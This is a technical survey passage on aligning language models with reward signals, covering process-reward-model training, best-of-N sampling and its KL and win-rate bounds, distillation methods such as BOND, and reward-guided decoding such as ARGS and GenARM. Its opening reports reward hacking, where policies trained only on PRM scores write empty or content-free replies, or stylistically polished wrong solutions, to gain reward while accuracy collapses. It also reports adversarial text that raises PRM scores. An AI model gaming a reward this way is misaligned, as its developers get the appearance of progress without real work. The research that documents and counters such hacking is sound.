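Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on problems from the 2024 AIME, using only PRM scores as rewards and no outcome check. Their summary reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but it combines results from two runs that failed in different ways.

| PRM used as the reward | PRM reward | Accuracy |
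|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion weights | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | Reached 1.0 within 100 updates | Fell to 0% |

With the Qwen PRM, the policy learned to write a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The researchers scored each solution by its weakest step, and a sentence with no mathematics has no wrong step. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar result, empty replies, with a different PRM. Scoring by the weakest step prevents padding, but a policy can still gain reward by doing no work and so making no mistakes.

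When trained on rewards from the Skywork PRM, the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To see what had earned the reward, the researchers reworded its solutions to unseen problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy's solutions. Rewording removed 43% of the gain over the untrained policy, which suggests that this part came from style. The remaining gain isn't evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy had hardly changed.

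They also ran an automated search for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. It worked very well against the smallest PRM, slightly against a 7-billion-parameter version from the same developer, and not at all against Qwen's. But Qwen's PRM produced the worst result in training, so resistance to this kind of search doesn't show that a PRM is safe to use as a reward.

The training experiment was an extreme case. An accuracy of 3–4% on the AIME's 30 problems is about one correct answer. A policy this small seldom writes a correct solution to such problems, so there was almost no good reasoning to reinforce, and fooling the PRM was the easiest way for the policy to increase its reward. Cheng and colleagues' models could already solve many of their training problems, and step rewards alone made them considerably better before the hacking began. The two papers suggest that PRM-only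 training can work for a while with a capable policy, but that developers need an independent measure of accuracy to know when to stop.

### Keeping the outcome check in charge

All of the strongest results above combine step scores with outcomes. Setlur and colleagues add a reward for progress to the outcome reward, and PRIME uses outcomes both to train its reward model and as a separate reward. PURE's combined version kept its main run stable with an answer key for only 800 of its 8,000 problems. A few checked answers help because tricks that score well with a PRM, such as replying with a greeting, always fail the answer check.

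The form of the step reward still matters in these combinations. If a solution can earn 8.4 in step rewards and only 1 for a correct answer, the answer check has little influence. Training on summed scores collapsed at update 25 even when Cheng and colleagues added the answer check. Exact progress rewards don't have this problem, because their total over a solution is limited by how far the chance of success can rise.

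Another way to reduce hacking is to replace the learned judge with a program. The compiler and solver checks used earlier to label steps could also supply rewards for steps written in a formal language, and a policy couldn't raise its reward by writing confident prose. The outcome check would still be necessary, because a valid step can be useless.

Agents may benefit most from step rewards, as they may from step scores at inference. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents for long tasks, calls process supervision a central technical problem because a single final reward becomes sparser and noisier as tasks get longer. The reward models it lists for this setting include AgentPRM, which scores the promise and progress of an agent's steps, and SWE-TRACE, which uses written criteria to score the work of software agents.

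*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts PRIME to agents. PRIME requires every outcome to be a success or a failure, which many agent tasks don't provide. The newer method learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, one better than the other, and gives each action a log-ratio reward like PRIME's. It adds up the rewards in each attempt and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to predict from the two totals which attempt is better. A developer can therefore derive step rewards from comparisons alone, even for tasks without an answer key.

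## Sampling many answers and keeping the best

A reply to a distressed user or a summary of a news story rarely divides into steps that are right or wrong. For such tasks, best-of-N can select among the reference model's answers with the same whole-answer score that RLHF uses for training. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that when preferences change, best-of-N requires developers to update only the reward model, whereas RLHF also requires them to retrain the language model.

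### How far selection moves the model

RLHF sets the distance from the reference model with β, and best-of-N sets it with N. To see how, give each answer a rank u, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. The rank of a random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N answers ranks below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer with rank u by N · u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the answers best-of-N returns. The average of log u over those answers is −1/N, which gives

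```
KL = log N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N
```

Best-of-N beats a single answer from the reference model with probability N/(N + 1) when the reward used to select the best answer also judges the comparison. All N + 1 answers are drawn from the reference model, so each is equally likely to score highest, and N of them belong to best-of-N.

| N | KL divergence, in nats | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
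| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

These win rates use the reward model as the judge, so they don't tell us how often people would agree.

Both derivations assume that no two samples tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound, as is the win-rate formula. If a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, and the win rate never exceeds 75%, however large N is. The KL formula is accurate for long answers that the model would hardly ever repeat, but it overestimates the divergence for a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", where many samples are identical. Papers that plot best-of-N using the formula therefore overstate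 its divergence, and its true trade-off between answer quality and divergence is at least as good as the one they show.

### One reward, two distributions

Best-of-N and RLHF can have different target distributions even when they use the same reward model. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 3.

| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 3) | Average reward | KL |
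|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| RLHF optimum, β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 1.13 | 0.46 |

The second row comes from the earlier formula for the RLHF optimum, a reweighting called exponential tilting. Best-of-4 returns A only if all four samples are A, which has probability 0.70⁴, or 0.24. All four are A or B with probability 0.95⁴, or 0.81, so it returns B with probability 0.81 − 0.24 = 0.57. It returns C with the remaining probability of 0.19.

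Tilting depends on the size of the rewards, while best-of-N depends only on their order. If C's reward fell from 3 to 2, its probability under tilting would drop from 0.42 to 0.21, but the best-of-4 probabilities would stay the same. Changing N doesn't make the two methods agree. With 11 samples, C's probability rises to 0.43, but A's falls to 0.02.

Raising β to about 1.16 lowers the tilted distribution's divergence to 0.46 nats, the same as best-of-4's. At that divergence, tilting has the higher average reward (1.32 against 1.13), but best-of-4 has the higher win rate (74% against 71%, counting ties as half a win).

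*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-N is an RLHF optimum for a different reward. If ties are negligible, that reward is log u, where u is the answer's rank from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and β is 1/(N − 1). Moving an answer's rank from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much reward as moving it from 0.5 to 1.0, so best-of-N does more to avoid bad answers than to seek out the best. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes log u harder to exploit than the raw reward.

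### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N samples N answers from the reference model and picks one at random, weighted by exp(reward/β). Jiao and colleagues proved that the distribution of the chosen answer converges to the RLHF optimum as N grows. Soft best-of-N becomes ordinary best-of-N as β approaches zero, and ordinary sampling from the reference model as β grows.

With β = 1 and four samples, soft best-of-N returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.49, 0.36 and 0.15. It returns C less often than either method in the table because the sample usually lacks C, and the random choice sometimes picks another answer even when C is present. With 100 samples, the probabilities are about 0.30, 0.29 and 0.40, close to the optimum.

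*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives the rate of convergence. The result is easiest to read with a measure of coverage from Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*. Let c be the average of π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over answers drawn from the optimum, so that a large c means that the reference model rarely writes the answers the optimum favours. Then

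```
KL(π_opt ‖ soft best-of-N)  ≤  log(1 + (c − 1)/N)
```

In the example, c is 4.0, and the bound is 0.56 nats for four samples and 0.03 for 100. Lowering β makes the optimum concentrate on rarer answers, which raises c and the number of samples needed.

Adjusting β as well as N also improves the trade-off between average reward and divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three answers, similar to the one above, in which ordinary best-of-N stays well below the maximum achievable reward until N is about 50. The soft version stays close to that maximum throughout, provided β isn't too small. Aminian and colleagues study soft selection mainly as protection against an imperfect reward model.

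*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) instead approximates ordinary best-of-N by tilting the model's distribution toward higher rewards. Under strong assumptions, the matching β is roughly the spread of the rewards divided by √(2 log N). Extra samples would therefore add pressure toward high rewards slowly, since going from 16 samples to 256 would lower β by only about 29%.

### How close best-of-N comes to the best trade-off

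Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derive the policy with the highest win rate against the reference model at a given divergence from it. They use win rate because, under their assumptions, comparisons show which answer is better but not by how much. The best policy is the RLHF optimum with the rank u in place of the reward, and best-of-N has a win rate almost as high. At 0.19 nats, the divergence of best-of-2, the highest possible win rate is 67.6%, and best-of-2 achieves 66.7%. At 0.64 nats, the figures are 80.4% and 80.0%.

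The corresponding result for average reward requires far more samples. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-N approaches the RLHF optimum as answers get longer. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions and has N growing exponentially with answer length. At a divergence of 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer would take e^10, or about 22,000, samples.

In experiments at equal divergence, best-of-N mostly outperforms trained policies. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) steered a GPT-2 model towards positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. Best-of-N had a better trade-off than PPO, DPO and the other trained methods they tried, on both win rate and average reward. It also came first when they summarised Reddit posts with N = 100 and a separate, larger reward model as the judge. It led at every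 sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are).

These results don't show that RLHF has the wrong objective, because trained policies may fall short of the optimum for that objective. The results also cover only a narrow range of divergence. The divergence of best-of-N grows with the logarithm of N, so reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples per prompt, whereas RLHF can increase divergence by training for longer. Even at equal divergence, best-of-N uses more compute per question because it generates N answers each time.

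Two methods can swap ranks depending on whether they are compared at equal divergence or equal computation. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-N with rewind-and-repeat, a method that keeps sampling until an answer reaches a set reward. If a share w of reference answers reaches that reward, rewind-and-repeat needs 1/w attempts on average, its win rate is 1 − w/2, and its divergence is log(1/w).

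| Method | Average number of samples | Win rate | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Rewind-and-repeat, w = 0.25 | 4 | 87.5% | 1.39 |
| Rewind-and-repeat, w = 0.53 | 1.9 | 74% | 0.64 |

With four samples on average, rewind-and-repeat wins more often. At equal divergence, best-of-N does.

### Answers too rare to sample

Best-of-N sampling can only return answers that the reference model generates. If a good answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a batch of 16 samples contains it 1.6% of the time and a batch of 1,000 contains it 63% of the time. A 95% chance of including it takes about 3,000 samples. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, the best of five possible answers has a probability of 1 in 10,000. As N grows, the divergence from the reference model levels off early and doesn't start rising again until N is near 10,000, because until then the samples almost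 never include the best answer.

A better selection rule wouldn't help, because no rule for choosing among N samples can raise an answer's probability above N times its reference probability. In the three-answer example, four samples can give C a probability of at most 0.20, while the RLHF optimum gives it 0.42. The 0.22 shortfall measures poor coverage, and *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the same quantity in a lower bound on the reward a policy must lose.

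Training has no such ceiling, since it can give an answer any probability the network can represent. But training also learns from samples, so a policy that never produces the good answer is never rewarded for it. For a single prompt with only one good answer, which resembles no other answer (a password, for example), training needs about as many attempts as sampling does.

Reinforcement learning has an advantage over best-of-N because finding a good answer once during training makes the policy more likely to write that answer again, and to write similar answers to other prompts. Best-of-N starts its search over for every question.

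Training can also work towards a rare answer in stages. Suppose a good reply needs three independent qualities, each present in a tenth of the model's replies, and the reward counts how many are present. Only one reply in 1,000 has all three, but 27% have at least one, so training has something to reinforce from the start. Once each quality appears in half the replies, 12.5% of replies have all three, and a set of 16 samples has an 88% chance of containing a good one. Training could not progress in stages if only complete replies earned a reward. Outcome rewards have this problem on long problems where no sampled solution is correct.

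Ziegler and colleagues' early experiments, in which training kept gaining reward where sampling had become impractical, are consistent with this. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, by Seamus, Raman and colleagues, adds theoretical support from a simplified setting, comparing supervised training on good answers with best-of-N for generating strings of bits. When the trained model can represent the right behaviour, training needs less data than best-of-N as the strings get longer, but this advantage isn't guaranteed otherwise.

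### Training a model to imitate the selection

Distillation trains a policy to write in one attempt the kind of answer best-of-N would have picked. Amini and colleagues tried the obvious method, training the model to imitate collected best-of-N answers, and found that it gave a poor trade-off between reward and divergence.

Sessa and colleagues attribute the weakness of imitation to the direction in which it measures divergence. Imitation penalises the policy for neglecting any answer best-of-N might return, so the policy can spread its probability too widely. Measuring divergence in the other direction penalises the policy for giving answers best-of-N would seldom return, and the policy may then concentrate on a few likely ones. Their method, BOND, minimises a weighted sum of the two divergences. On a summarisation task with N = 8, equal weights brought the policy close to best-of-N by both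 measures.

A large N takes a lot of compute, but applying best-of-2 to the output of best-of-2 gives the same result as best-of-4, and ten rounds give best-of-1,024. BOND therefore trains the policy to imitate the best of a few samples from an earlier version of itself, then updates that earlier version and repeats. In the summarisation experiment, reward levelled off with N fixed at 4, 8 or 16 but kept rising with the repeated method. If each round of best-of-2 worked perfectly, the probability of a best answer that the original policy gives once in 1,000 samples would roughly double each round and reach 64% after ten. A real run draws only a few samples per prompt, so it depends on similar prompts to supply the rare successes.

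The practical version, J-BOND, samples three answers per prompt, one from the policy and two from an "anchor", a moving average of the policy's past weights. The policy learns to imitate the better anchor answer, and its own answer receives a penalty of log 16 if it scores below both anchor answers. An answer of median quality does so a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is log 2, the same as under the log-rank reward. On Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, J-BOND earned more reward at each divergence than REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, did at any of four settings of β. Google used J-BOND to tune the Gemma 1.1 models.

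Amini and colleagues minimise only the second kind of divergence, using PPO. Before training, they estimate the ranks from a sample of reference answers to each prompt. N is then only a number in the objective, so raising it requires no more samples. About 200 reference answers were enough for stable estimates, and even 32, which took ten minutes on one GPU, gave competitive results.

Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, trains the model to imitate the best of the N samples and to favour it over the worst by an amount derived from the best-of-N formula. On a dialogue task with N = 8, BoNBoN had much higher win rates than other trained methods that changed the length of the answers as little.

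BoNBoN fared less well in Amini and colleagues' comparison. They pooled the film-review results of all the trained methods and kept each point unless another had both higher reward and lower divergence.

| Method | Share of the best points, by win rate | Share of the best points, by average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-N | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

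Each group found its own method best, but on different tasks, so the ranking of the distillation methods is uncertain. It is clearer that they fall short of actual best-of-N. On the Reddit summaries, the variational method beat PPO at low sampling temperatures and roughly equalled it at high ones, but best-of-N outperformed both.

### Training a model for the selection it will meet

A developer can also sample several answers from a trained model and show the user only the best one. Standard RLHF isn't designed for this, because it improves the average answer. In best-of-4 sampling, a model that writes one excellent answer and three poor ones would suit the user better than a model that writes four decent ones.

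In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) train a model to maximize its win rate against a reference model when both use the same selection procedure. They prove that, for any such procedure, some transformed reward makes ordinary RLHF produce the best policy. The exact transformation depends on the policy it leads to, so it is impractical to compute for a real model. But for best-of-N, a good transformation depends only on an answer's rank, and they could search for one on a toy model.

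Their method has three steps:

1. Draw 100 reference answers to each training prompt, and replace each new answer's reward with the share of them it beats. This is an estimate of its rank u.
2. Transform the rank. For best-of-4 they use exp(10u), which makes a rise from 0.9 to 1.0 worth about 55 times as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.6.
3. Run PPO on the transformed reward.

The same approach can prepare a model for an attacker who samples many answers and keeps the most harmful one. The worst answer matters here, so the transformation is −exp(−10u), which gives the most weight to improving the lowest-ranked answers.

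They tested this with N = 4 on a version of Google's PaLM 2. Compared with the best competing method, the win rate after selection was up to 3% higher for helpfulness, up to 8% higher for summaries and up to 5% higher against the simulated attacker. The judge was a reward model built on a larger PaLM 2, which agrees with human preferences about 77% of the time, so the smaller gains warrant some caution. Tuning for the wrong N did little harm, since a transformation suited to best-of-2 or best-of-4 still beat the competing methods at N = 32.

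Part of the benefit comes from the first step, using ranks as the reward. With no further transformation, the model did as well as or better than BOND and BoNBoN at equal divergence, even when it gave only one answer. It also matched GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several fresh answers to each prompt, and came closer to the trade-off of best-of-N. This suggests that RLHF falls short of best-of-N partly because the scale of the raw reward varies from prompt to prompt.

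In *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) note that InfAlign's practical method works only for selection methods like best-of-N, with a single reward and win rate as the goal. They train one model for later selection under several rewards, which may conflict. In their example, an answer is a number y between 0 and 1. One user's reward is 1 − y², which is highest at 0, and another's is 1 − (1 − y)², which is highest at 1. A model trained on the average of the two rewards always answers 0.5, which gives each user a reward of 0.75, and drawing more samples doesn't help because they are all the same. If each user will pick the better of two samples, the best model spreads its answers evenly from 0 to 1, and each user's expected reward rises to 0.83. With more samples per user, the best model concentrates its answers near 0 and 1.

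## Steering the answer while it is being written

Best-of-N generates N complete answers and can't fix one that starts badly. Reward-guided decoding changes next-token probabilities while the model is writing, making tokens that lead to high-reward answers more likely. In most versions, the model writes only one answer.

### What the RLHF optimum implies for the next token

The RLHF optimum reweights whole answers by exp(reward/β). Adding up its probabilities for all the answers that continue with a token z gives the probability of that token:

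```
π_opt(z | prefix)  ∝  π_ref(z | prefix) · exp( V(prefix + z) / β )

V(prefix) = β · log( average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions )
```

The prefix is the prompt and the text written so far, and V(prefix) is its soft value. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known result that following this rule step by step reproduces the RLHF optimum exactly. The normalising constant at each step, exp(V(prefix)/β), cancels the factor from the step before, so once the answer is complete, only exp(reward/β) and a constant for the prompt remain.

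Here is one step with two candidate tokens and β = 0.5.

| Next token | Reference probability | Soft value | exp(value/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 1.98 | 0.69 |

The soft value of a prefix can be higher than the plain average of its future rewards, because later tokens will also be steered towards high-reward completions. Suppose half of a prefix's completions earn 1 and half earn 0. The plain average is 0.5, but at β = 0.5 the soft value is 0.72. A second prefix whose completions all earn 0.6 has a plain average and a soft value of 0.6, so it ranks above the first prefix by plain average but below it by soft value.

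Computing V exactly would mean summing over every possible ending. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues call this intractable in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). Practical methods therefore estimate V, and the errors add up. Madhow and colleagues bound the distance between the steered model and the RLHF optimum. If the estimates are equally inaccurate at every token, the bound grows with the square root of the answer's length. It also grows exponentially with 1/β, so stronger steering needs more accurate values.

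RLHF's reward model is the obvious source of value estimates, but it was trained only on comparisons of finished answers. That training doesn't determine how it scores half a sentence, so the score need not be an average over the possible endings. For example, a reply to a distressed user that so far reads "You should stop" might continue with "blaming yourself" or "complaining". A good value estimate would weigh both endings by their likelihood, while a reward model may just give the fragment a low score because it is curt.

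### Scoring prefixes with an ordinary reward model

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses an ordinary reward model to help choose each token. At each position, it appends each of the k most likely next tokens to the text and scores the k results with the reward model. It multiplies each reward by a weight w, adds the language model's own score for the token, and picks the token with the highest total. This needs no training beyond that of the reward model, but it takes k reward-model calls per token. With k = 10 and a base model of 2.7 billion parameters, answers took 1.9 times as long as with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

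On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.6% over greedy decoding. The same reward model steered and scored the answers, so the gain mostly shows that the search works. In a more independent check, GPT-4 rated the ARGS answer at least as good as the greedy one on 64.3% of 300 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness.

The weight w has to stay moderate. As Khanov and colleagues raised it, the average reward rose and then fell, and at high weights the answers drifted away from the prompt. They suspect that a large weight favours short-term reward, since ARGS picks whichever token makes the text so far look best. Their answers stopped at 128 tokens, which may have hidden the worst of the problem. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) found that ARGS did poorly on long answers, which often turned into gibberish.

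### Learning the value of a prefix

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a separate prefix scorer to predict the reward that the finished answer will earn. They compare two ways of training it:

- CD-FUDGE trains the scorer on the reference model's answers to predict the final reward from every prefix, much like Yu and colleagues' scorer for mathematics.
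- CD-Q trains the score of each prefix towards the average score of its possible next tokens, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. Only finished answers use the real reward. The answers can come from elsewhere, but training needs the reference model's next-token probabilities.

Training either scorer requires prompts, answers and a reward model to score the answers, but no new human labels. Steering then calls the scorer once per token.

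Both scorers learn the expected reward rather than the soft value. Mudgal and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal for an objective that trades off expected reward against divergence separately at each token. RLHF makes that trade-off over whole answers, so even a perfect prefix scorer would not reproduce RLHF's optimum.

When the reward was the length of the answer, token-by-token steering lengthened answers more than PPO, DPO or IPO (a variant of DPO) did for the same divergence from the reference model. It offered little improvement over those methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, where the reward is noisier. The prefix scorers' choices between two finished answers matched people's choices about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them.

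### Choosing a block at a time

The same scorer can choose between longer pieces of text. In block-wise selection, the reference model generates K continuations of M tokens each, the scorer picks the best one, and the process repeats from there. If M is the length of the whole answer, this is ordinary best-of-K.

Shorter blocks move the model further for the same amount of sampling. Mudgal and colleagues bound the divergence by taking the earlier best-of-N formula, replacing N with K, and multiplying the result by the number of blocks. In every row below, the model samples 512 tokens to produce a 128-token answer with K = 4.

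| Block length | Number of blocks | Bound on KL, in nats | N that gives best-of-N the same bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 32 | 4 | 2.55 | about 34 |
| 16 | 8 | 5.09 | about 440 |

In the experiment on answer length, block-wise CD-Q matched best-of-50 with only K = 6. Users also wait less, because the system can show each block as soon as it has chosen it. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for several rewards at once, with four candidates per 16-token block achieving a higher worst-case reward than best-of-16.

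When Mudgal and colleagues compared blocks of up to 32 tokens at equal divergence from the reference model, however, longer blocks generally had a higher win rate on helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-K did better still. This is likely because scores are more reliable for longer text, and best-of-K applies the reward model to finished answers. Short blocks therefore suit a developer with limited computation, but longer ones are better for staying close to the reference model.

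### Borrowing values from an aligned model

A prefix scorer trained on the reference model's answers judges a prefix by how that model would continue it, but the steered model will write something better. *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates values using a model already aligned by preference training, such as a public DPO model. For each of ten candidate tokens, the aligned model writes a continuation and an ordinary reward model scores the completed text. Reward models are trained on finished answers like these, so nobody has to train a separate prefix scorer. If the aligned model was trained on a different reward, the method reweights its continuations to correct for the difference.

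The method is slow because it generates ten continuations for every token of the answer. In Xu and colleagues' timings with 7-billion-weight models, it took 131 seconds to write 128 tokens, even with continuations cut to 20 tokens, while ARGS took 8 seconds.

### Reward models that score every next token

Xu and colleagues avoid both the continuations and the unfinished answers by changing the form of the reward model. Theirs is a language model π_r, and an answer's reward is the sum of the log probabilities that π_r gives its tokens. Training uses ordinary preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss on the two sums, so the data needs are the same as for RLHF's reward model. At inference the two models' probabilities multiply:

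```
new probability of z  ∝  π_ref(z | prefix) · π_r(z | prefix)^(1/β)
```

If the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and π_r gives them 0.2 and 0.8, then with β = 1 the new probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73. Each token takes one pass through each model. Writing 128 tokens took 7 seconds.

Restricting rewards to log probabilities loses nothing in principle, because subtracting a constant that depends only on the prompt can turn any reward into a log probability without changing the predicted preferences or the RLHF optimum. This proof applies to whole answers, but GenARM multiplies and renormalises the two models' probabilities one token at a time. That leaves out how well the models will agree later in the answer, so GenARM's rule is still an approximation.

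A small reward model can steer a much larger language model. Xu and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to guide Tülu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions, this guidance beat best-of-16 at every size. For the 70-billion model, it closed more than 70% of the gap between the untuned model and its DPO version.

Developers can also train one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then multiply the language model's next-token probabilities by the outputs of both, each raised to an exponent that the user can change at any time. *PARM* (2025) builds on this approach and, according to *UniARM* (2026), replaces the separate reward models with a single one whose parameters it adjusts to the user's preferences.

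Proxy tuning and emulated fine-tuning get token scores from two existing versions of a small model, one before and one after preference training. The ratio of their probabilities captures what the training changed, by the same link between rewards and log ratios that DPO uses. The large model's probabilities are multiplied by this ratio:

```
new probability of z  ∝  π_large(z) · π_small,tuned(z) / π_small,untuned(z)
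```

Suppose the large model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and tuning moved the small model from an even split to 0.3 and 0.7. The small model's ratios of tuned to untuned probability are 0.6 and 1.4. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios and rescaling gives 0.39 and 0.61. This takes two small-model calls per token, and it needs no new data if both versions of the small model already exist. The log of the same ratio can also score chunks of text. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, describe a beam search over chunks that originally used this score, though they use a reward model instead.

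### Reward gradients at a few uncertain positions

All these methods choose among tokens or blocks to which the reference model already assigns high probability. Lin and Zhang's method, GGRO, uses the reward model's gradient to propose tokens the reference model might not have generated. It intervenes only where the model's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its next-token distribution, is high. Their usual threshold for safety and helpfulness is 1.5, roughly the entropy of an even choice among four or five tokens.

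GGRO works through the answer in segments:

1. The model writes greedily until the entropy reaches the threshold.
2. The reward model scores this segment, and its gradient estimates how replacing the first token would change the score.
3. The method puts the most promising replacement, called a nudging token, at the start and has the model rewrite the segment.
4. After up to eight versions, it keeps the one with the highest reward and moves on.

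Step 2 follows the paper's stated aim rather than its printed formula, which has the opposite sign and would favour tokens that lower the reward.

GGRO needs an existing reward model and access to its gradients, but no additional training data. On an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion weights, GGRO compared with best-of-64 as follows.

| Measure | No steering | Best-of-64 | GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|
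| Harmful requests answered, with a compliant opening already written | 54.0% | 34.3% | 26.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Helpfulness score from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.03 | 8.67 | 8.75 |
| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | 44.1% | 52.5% | 54.0% |
| Minutes for 100 MMLU-Pro questions | not reported | 1,293 | 367 |

The gradient accounts for much of the safety gain. When Lin and Zhang replaced the nudging tokens with ordinary samples, the share of harmful requests answered rose from 26% to 38%. Nudging tokens made up about 10% of all tokens at the usual threshold. On a model with 3 billion weights and a weaker reward model, the gains were smaller and GGRO only tied with best-of-64 on helpfulness. GGRO was also slower than best-of-64 for short answers.

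### How steering compares with training

Early comparisons with trained models looked very favourable to steering. Khanov and colleagues report that ARGS did at least as well as PPO on 72.3% of prompts, with GPT-4 as judge and a base model of 1.3 billion weights. Chakraborty and colleagues report 70.0% to 77.3% for Transfer Q* against DPO, in three tests with the same judge and models of about 7 billion weights.

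Both figures count ties as successes, so two equally good methods that tied 40% of the time would each score 70%. Transfer Q* also applies its values to the DPO model's token probabilities, so its result shows that steering can improve a DPO model, not that steering can replace DPO.

Xu and colleagues retested these methods against DPO on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with GPT-4 judging 300 prompts. Their comparison includes CARDS, which samples short segments until an ordinary reward model accepts one.

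| Method | Beat DPO | Tied | Lost to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% |
| Transfer Q* | 31.0% | 5.4% | 63.6% |
| CARDS | 37.9% | 8.1% | 54.0% |
| GenARM | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% |

The shortened continuations may explain part of Transfer Q*'s reversal, because the reward model was again scoring unfinished answers. GenARM's near-tie with DPO is the best result here for token-by-token steering, though it comes from the group that developed the method. With the larger Tülu 2 models, GenARM nearly matched DPO at 13 billion parameters and fell short at 70 billion.

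Chittepu and colleagues got less encouraging results in their 2026 comparison on a 3-billion-weight Llama model. They tested ARGS, CD-Q and PARGS. PARGS trains a reward model on prefixes by giving each one the label of its full answer, which can be wrong because a rejected answer may have started well. Separate 7-billion-weight models judged helpfulness and harm. By their scores, all three methods made the model less harmful but also less helpful than before steering. Best-of-N balanced helpfulness and harm best among the inference-time methods, and Safe-RLHF, a version of RLHF with a limit on harm, did so best overall. GPT-4o-mini gave a broadly similar ranking. The comparison did not include GenARM, and CD-Q had to be reimplemented because its code was not available.

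Block-wise selection has done better against training. In Mudgal and colleagues' tests on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, it clearly beat PPO and IPO on helpfulness and harmlessness at equal divergence, with the larger PaLM 2-L as judge. Training the model with DPO first still reduced the sampling required, from 32 candidates per block to 8 for the same result. With four candidates per block, though, block-wise selection on the DPO model did only about as well as best-of-4 on the same model.

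### Mismatched vocabularies and hidden probabilities

Multiplying two models' probabilities works only if both models use the same tokens. If one model treats "kindness" as a single token and the other splits it into "kind" and "ness", there is no matching pair of numbers to multiply. This limits GenARM and proxy tuning mostly to models from one family, and Xu and colleagues' experiments never combine models from different families. Methods that score text avoid the problem because the scorer can split the text into its own tokens. For example, Mudgal and colleagues' prefix scorer worked without retraining on larger PaLM 2 models, where it performed about as well as best-of-K.

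Companies that sell access to closed models often return only text, which rules out any method that edits token probabilities. Block-wise selection still works if the service can continue a given prefix. Rejection sampling can follow the exact rule with the same access. The model proposes a next token, and the system accepts it with probability exp(V/β − B), where B is at least as large as any value of V/β, or rejects it and samples another.

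The choice of B determines how many proposals the system needs for each accepted token. In the two-token example, V/β is 0.4 for A and 1.6 for B. The system accepts about 14% of proposals with a bound of 3 and 58% with a bound of 1.6, and the accepted tokens follow the same 0.31 and 0.69 split in both cases. Madhow and colleagues train a model to predict a suitable bound for each prefix, tolerating a small error when a value exceeds it. On LLaDA, a language model that fills in text by diffusion instead of writing from left to right, their method matched best-of-N's results on a fixed prompt with 20% to 40% fewer queries.

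## Choosing how hard to optimise against an imperfect reward

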